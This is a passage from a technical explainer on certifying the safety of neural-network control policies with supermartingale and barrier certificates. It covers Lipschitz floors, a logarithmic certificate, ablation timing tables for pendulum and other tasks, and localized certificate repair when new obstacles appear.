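with the distance in the 1-norm. No choice of layers or training method can get below this. In their pendulum task the sets are 0.3 apart. For ρ = 0.8 the floor is 4/0.3 ≈ 13, but for ρ = 0.999999 it is about 3.3 million.

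At the higher probability, the grid check needs too many cells to be practical. At an initial state outside the target, v is at most 1, and because v is never negative, it can't fall by more than 1. The margin therefore has to be below 1. Badings and colleagues' version of the check compares the expected next value with the lowest value of v in the cell, which removes the final L_v from K. Even so, K is at least 1.79 times L_v for the pendulum, and τ has to be below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Covering just the initial states outside the target would take about 7 × 10¹² cells, whatever the policy.

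### Taking logarithms

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a network V to represent the natural logarithm of v. V must be at most 0 at the initial states and at least log(1/(1 − ρ)) at the unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least log(1/(1 − ρ)) divided by the same distance.

| Probability ρ | Floor for v, pendulum | Floor for V = log v, pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 | 5.4 |
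| 0.9 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 330 | 15 |
| 0.9999 | 33,330 | 31 |
| 0.999999 | 3.3 million | 46 |

The trained networks follow this pattern. For the pendulum, the average bound on V's Lipschitz constant rose from 11 at ρ = 0.8 to 120 at ρ = 0.999999. That is a factor of about eleven, compared with 8.6 for the floor.

The exponential e^V still has to satisfy the original conditions, so the grid test becomes

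log E[exp(V(next state))] < V(x) − K·τ,

where E is the average over the noise, K is now built from the constant of V, and V(x) again stands for the lowest value in the cell. For any fixed noise, moving from the grid point to another state in the cell raises V at the next state by at most K·τ. It thus multiplies v by at most e^{Kτ}, and this factor carries over to the average. The test therefore demands that v fall by a certain percentage, whereas the ordinary margin is a fixed amount. Where v is small the required decrease is also small, which is the same advantage that local constants have.

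Suppose ρ = 0.9999, V = 5 in a cell, K = 2 and τ = 0.01. In terms of v, the expected value has to fall from about 148 to below 145.5. An ordinary check would need a Lipschitz constant that is valid up to v = 10,000, and that constant is 20,000. The expected value would then have to be below −52, which is impossible. To bring the requirement back to 145.5, the grid would have to be nearly 70 times finer in each direction.

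The logarithm makes the condition harder to meet, because the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. If the noise moves V up or down by 1 with equal probability, the left-hand side rises by 0.43, so V has to fall by more than that on average. Badings and colleagues report that the lower floor outweighs this in practice.

### What each change contributes

They ran four versions of the program to separate the effect of the logarithm from that of the tighter network bounds, which use weighted norms and averaged activations: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. The policy and certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Every version ran with ten random seeds and a 30-minute limit. The table gives average times in seconds, and a dash means at least three of the ten runs did not finish.

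| Task and version | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neither | 721 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pendulum, tighter bounds | 108 | 191 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pendulum, logarithm | 226 | 229 | 235 | 216 | 221 | 239 | 218 |
| Pendulum, both | 77 | 71 | 72 | 85 | 99 | 107 | 137 |
| Linear system, neither | 88 | 89 | 86 | 308 | 699 | – | – |
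| Linear system, tighter bounds | 45 | 42 | 51 | 79 | 180 | 545 | – |
| Linear system, logarithm | 54 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 51 |
| Linear system, both | 47 | 50 | 52 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 42 |
| Hard layout, neither | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hard layout, tighter bounds | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hard layout, logarithm | 283 | 386 | 497 | 668 | – | – | – |
| Hard layout, both | 103 | 109 | 109 | 110 | 127 | 138 | 175 |
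| Collision avoidance, neither | 252 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Collision avoidance, tighter bounds | 117 | 152 | 180 | 391 | – | – | – |
| Collision avoidance, logarithm | 107 | 116 | 126 | 147 | 170 | 188 | 227 |
| Collision avoidance, both | 69 | 68 | 81 | 94 | 108 | 122 | 137 |

For the pendulum at a probability of 0.8, the tighter bounds save more time than the logarithm. From 0.95 upwards, only the versions with the logarithm finish, and their times hardly change at first as the probability rises. The tighter bounds then make the check two to three times faster on the pendulum, but they can't replace the logarithm, because the floor applies to the true constant and they only reduce the error in the estimate of L_v.

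The hard layout uses the same linear system, but with unsafe strips between the initial states and the target. Tighter bounds alone were not enough at any probability, even 0.8, where the floor for v is only 10. Avoiding the strips requires a much steeper certificate than the floor does. With both changes, V's bound averaged 94 at a probability of 0.8, where the floor for V is 4.

Systems with more state variables are much harder. On a triple integrator, a linear system with three state variables, the full method finished in about eight to nine minutes at probabilities from 0.9 to 0.999999. Using the logarithm alone took about 20 minutes, and up to two of the ten runs timed out. Using tighter bounds alone worked only at the lower probabilities. On a planar robot, also with three state variables, only the full method succeeded, in five to seven minutes, but it failed at 0.999999. For a drone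 with four state variables, Badings and colleagues reduced the networks to two hidden layers and allowed 90 minutes. The method proved probabilities of up to 0.9999 in five of the ten runs.

### What a timeout means

When time runs out, the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown", which is correct because a timeout does not refute the policy. A grid point that misses the margin may pass on a finer grid. A point where v actually rises on average refutes only the certificate v, and another certificate might work for the same policy. Refuting the policy would require showing that it fails too often, for example by simulating many runs.

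For example, in the pendulum rows at 0.95, the version without either change times out, while the full method succeeds in 72 seconds on the same task from the same kind of starting policy. The timeout does not show that the policy was unsafe.

The settings of the certificate's loss can also affect whether a policy passes verification. Badings and colleagues started from pendulum policies that other reinforcement-learning algorithms had trained without penalizing the Lipschitz constant. With one setting of the loss, policies trained for a million steps by three of the four algorithms failed verification at a required probability of 0.999999. With another setting, policies trained in the same way passed in 334 to 498 seconds on average.

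When the learner succeeds, its proof applies to the policy it adjusted while training the certificate, which may behave differently from the one the engineer supplied. Žikelić and colleagues tested the effect of adjusting the policy by starting from policies with only a fifth of the usual training. With the policy frozen, the program found no certificate for any of the three tasks before the time limit. When training could also change the policy, the program proved 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The frozen policies may have been bad, but a timeout can also occur when a policy is good.

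### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate covers only the unsafe states known when it was made. If an obstacle appears later, most of the state space has not changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces only the part near the obstacle, instead of training a new policy and certificate from scratch.

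They study noise-free systems and use barrier certificates, which prove that a system never enters an unsafe set but not that it reaches a goal. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at all initial states and positive at all unsafe states. At every safe state x, the value of B at the next state must be at most λ·B(x), for a constant λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at or below zero from any initial state, so the system cannot become unsafe.

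The repair method searches a box around the new obstacle for a local certificate B_new. It first keeps the policy fixed and adjusts only the old certificate by solving a linear program. If this fails, it adjusts the policy and certificate jointly inside the box, and as a last resort it retrains both there. Lv and colleagues assume that the dynamics, policy and certificate are Lipschitz continuous, and they check the conditions inside the box on a finite grid. A small box needs far fewer grid points than the whole state space.

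The two certificates must also be compatible where the system crosses the edge of the box. Suppose λ = 0.5 and B lies between −2 and −1 at the states from which the system enters. The scaled local certificate α·B_new must then be at most 0.5 × (−2) = −1 at every state where it arrives. If B_new is at most −0.25 there, α = 4 is large enough. A similar condition for leaving the box limits how large α can be.

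In tests on four systems with five new obstacles, the local repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, even though the repair found a safe policy with a certificate in each of them. Where retraining succeeded, it took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2 percent less reward than the originals.
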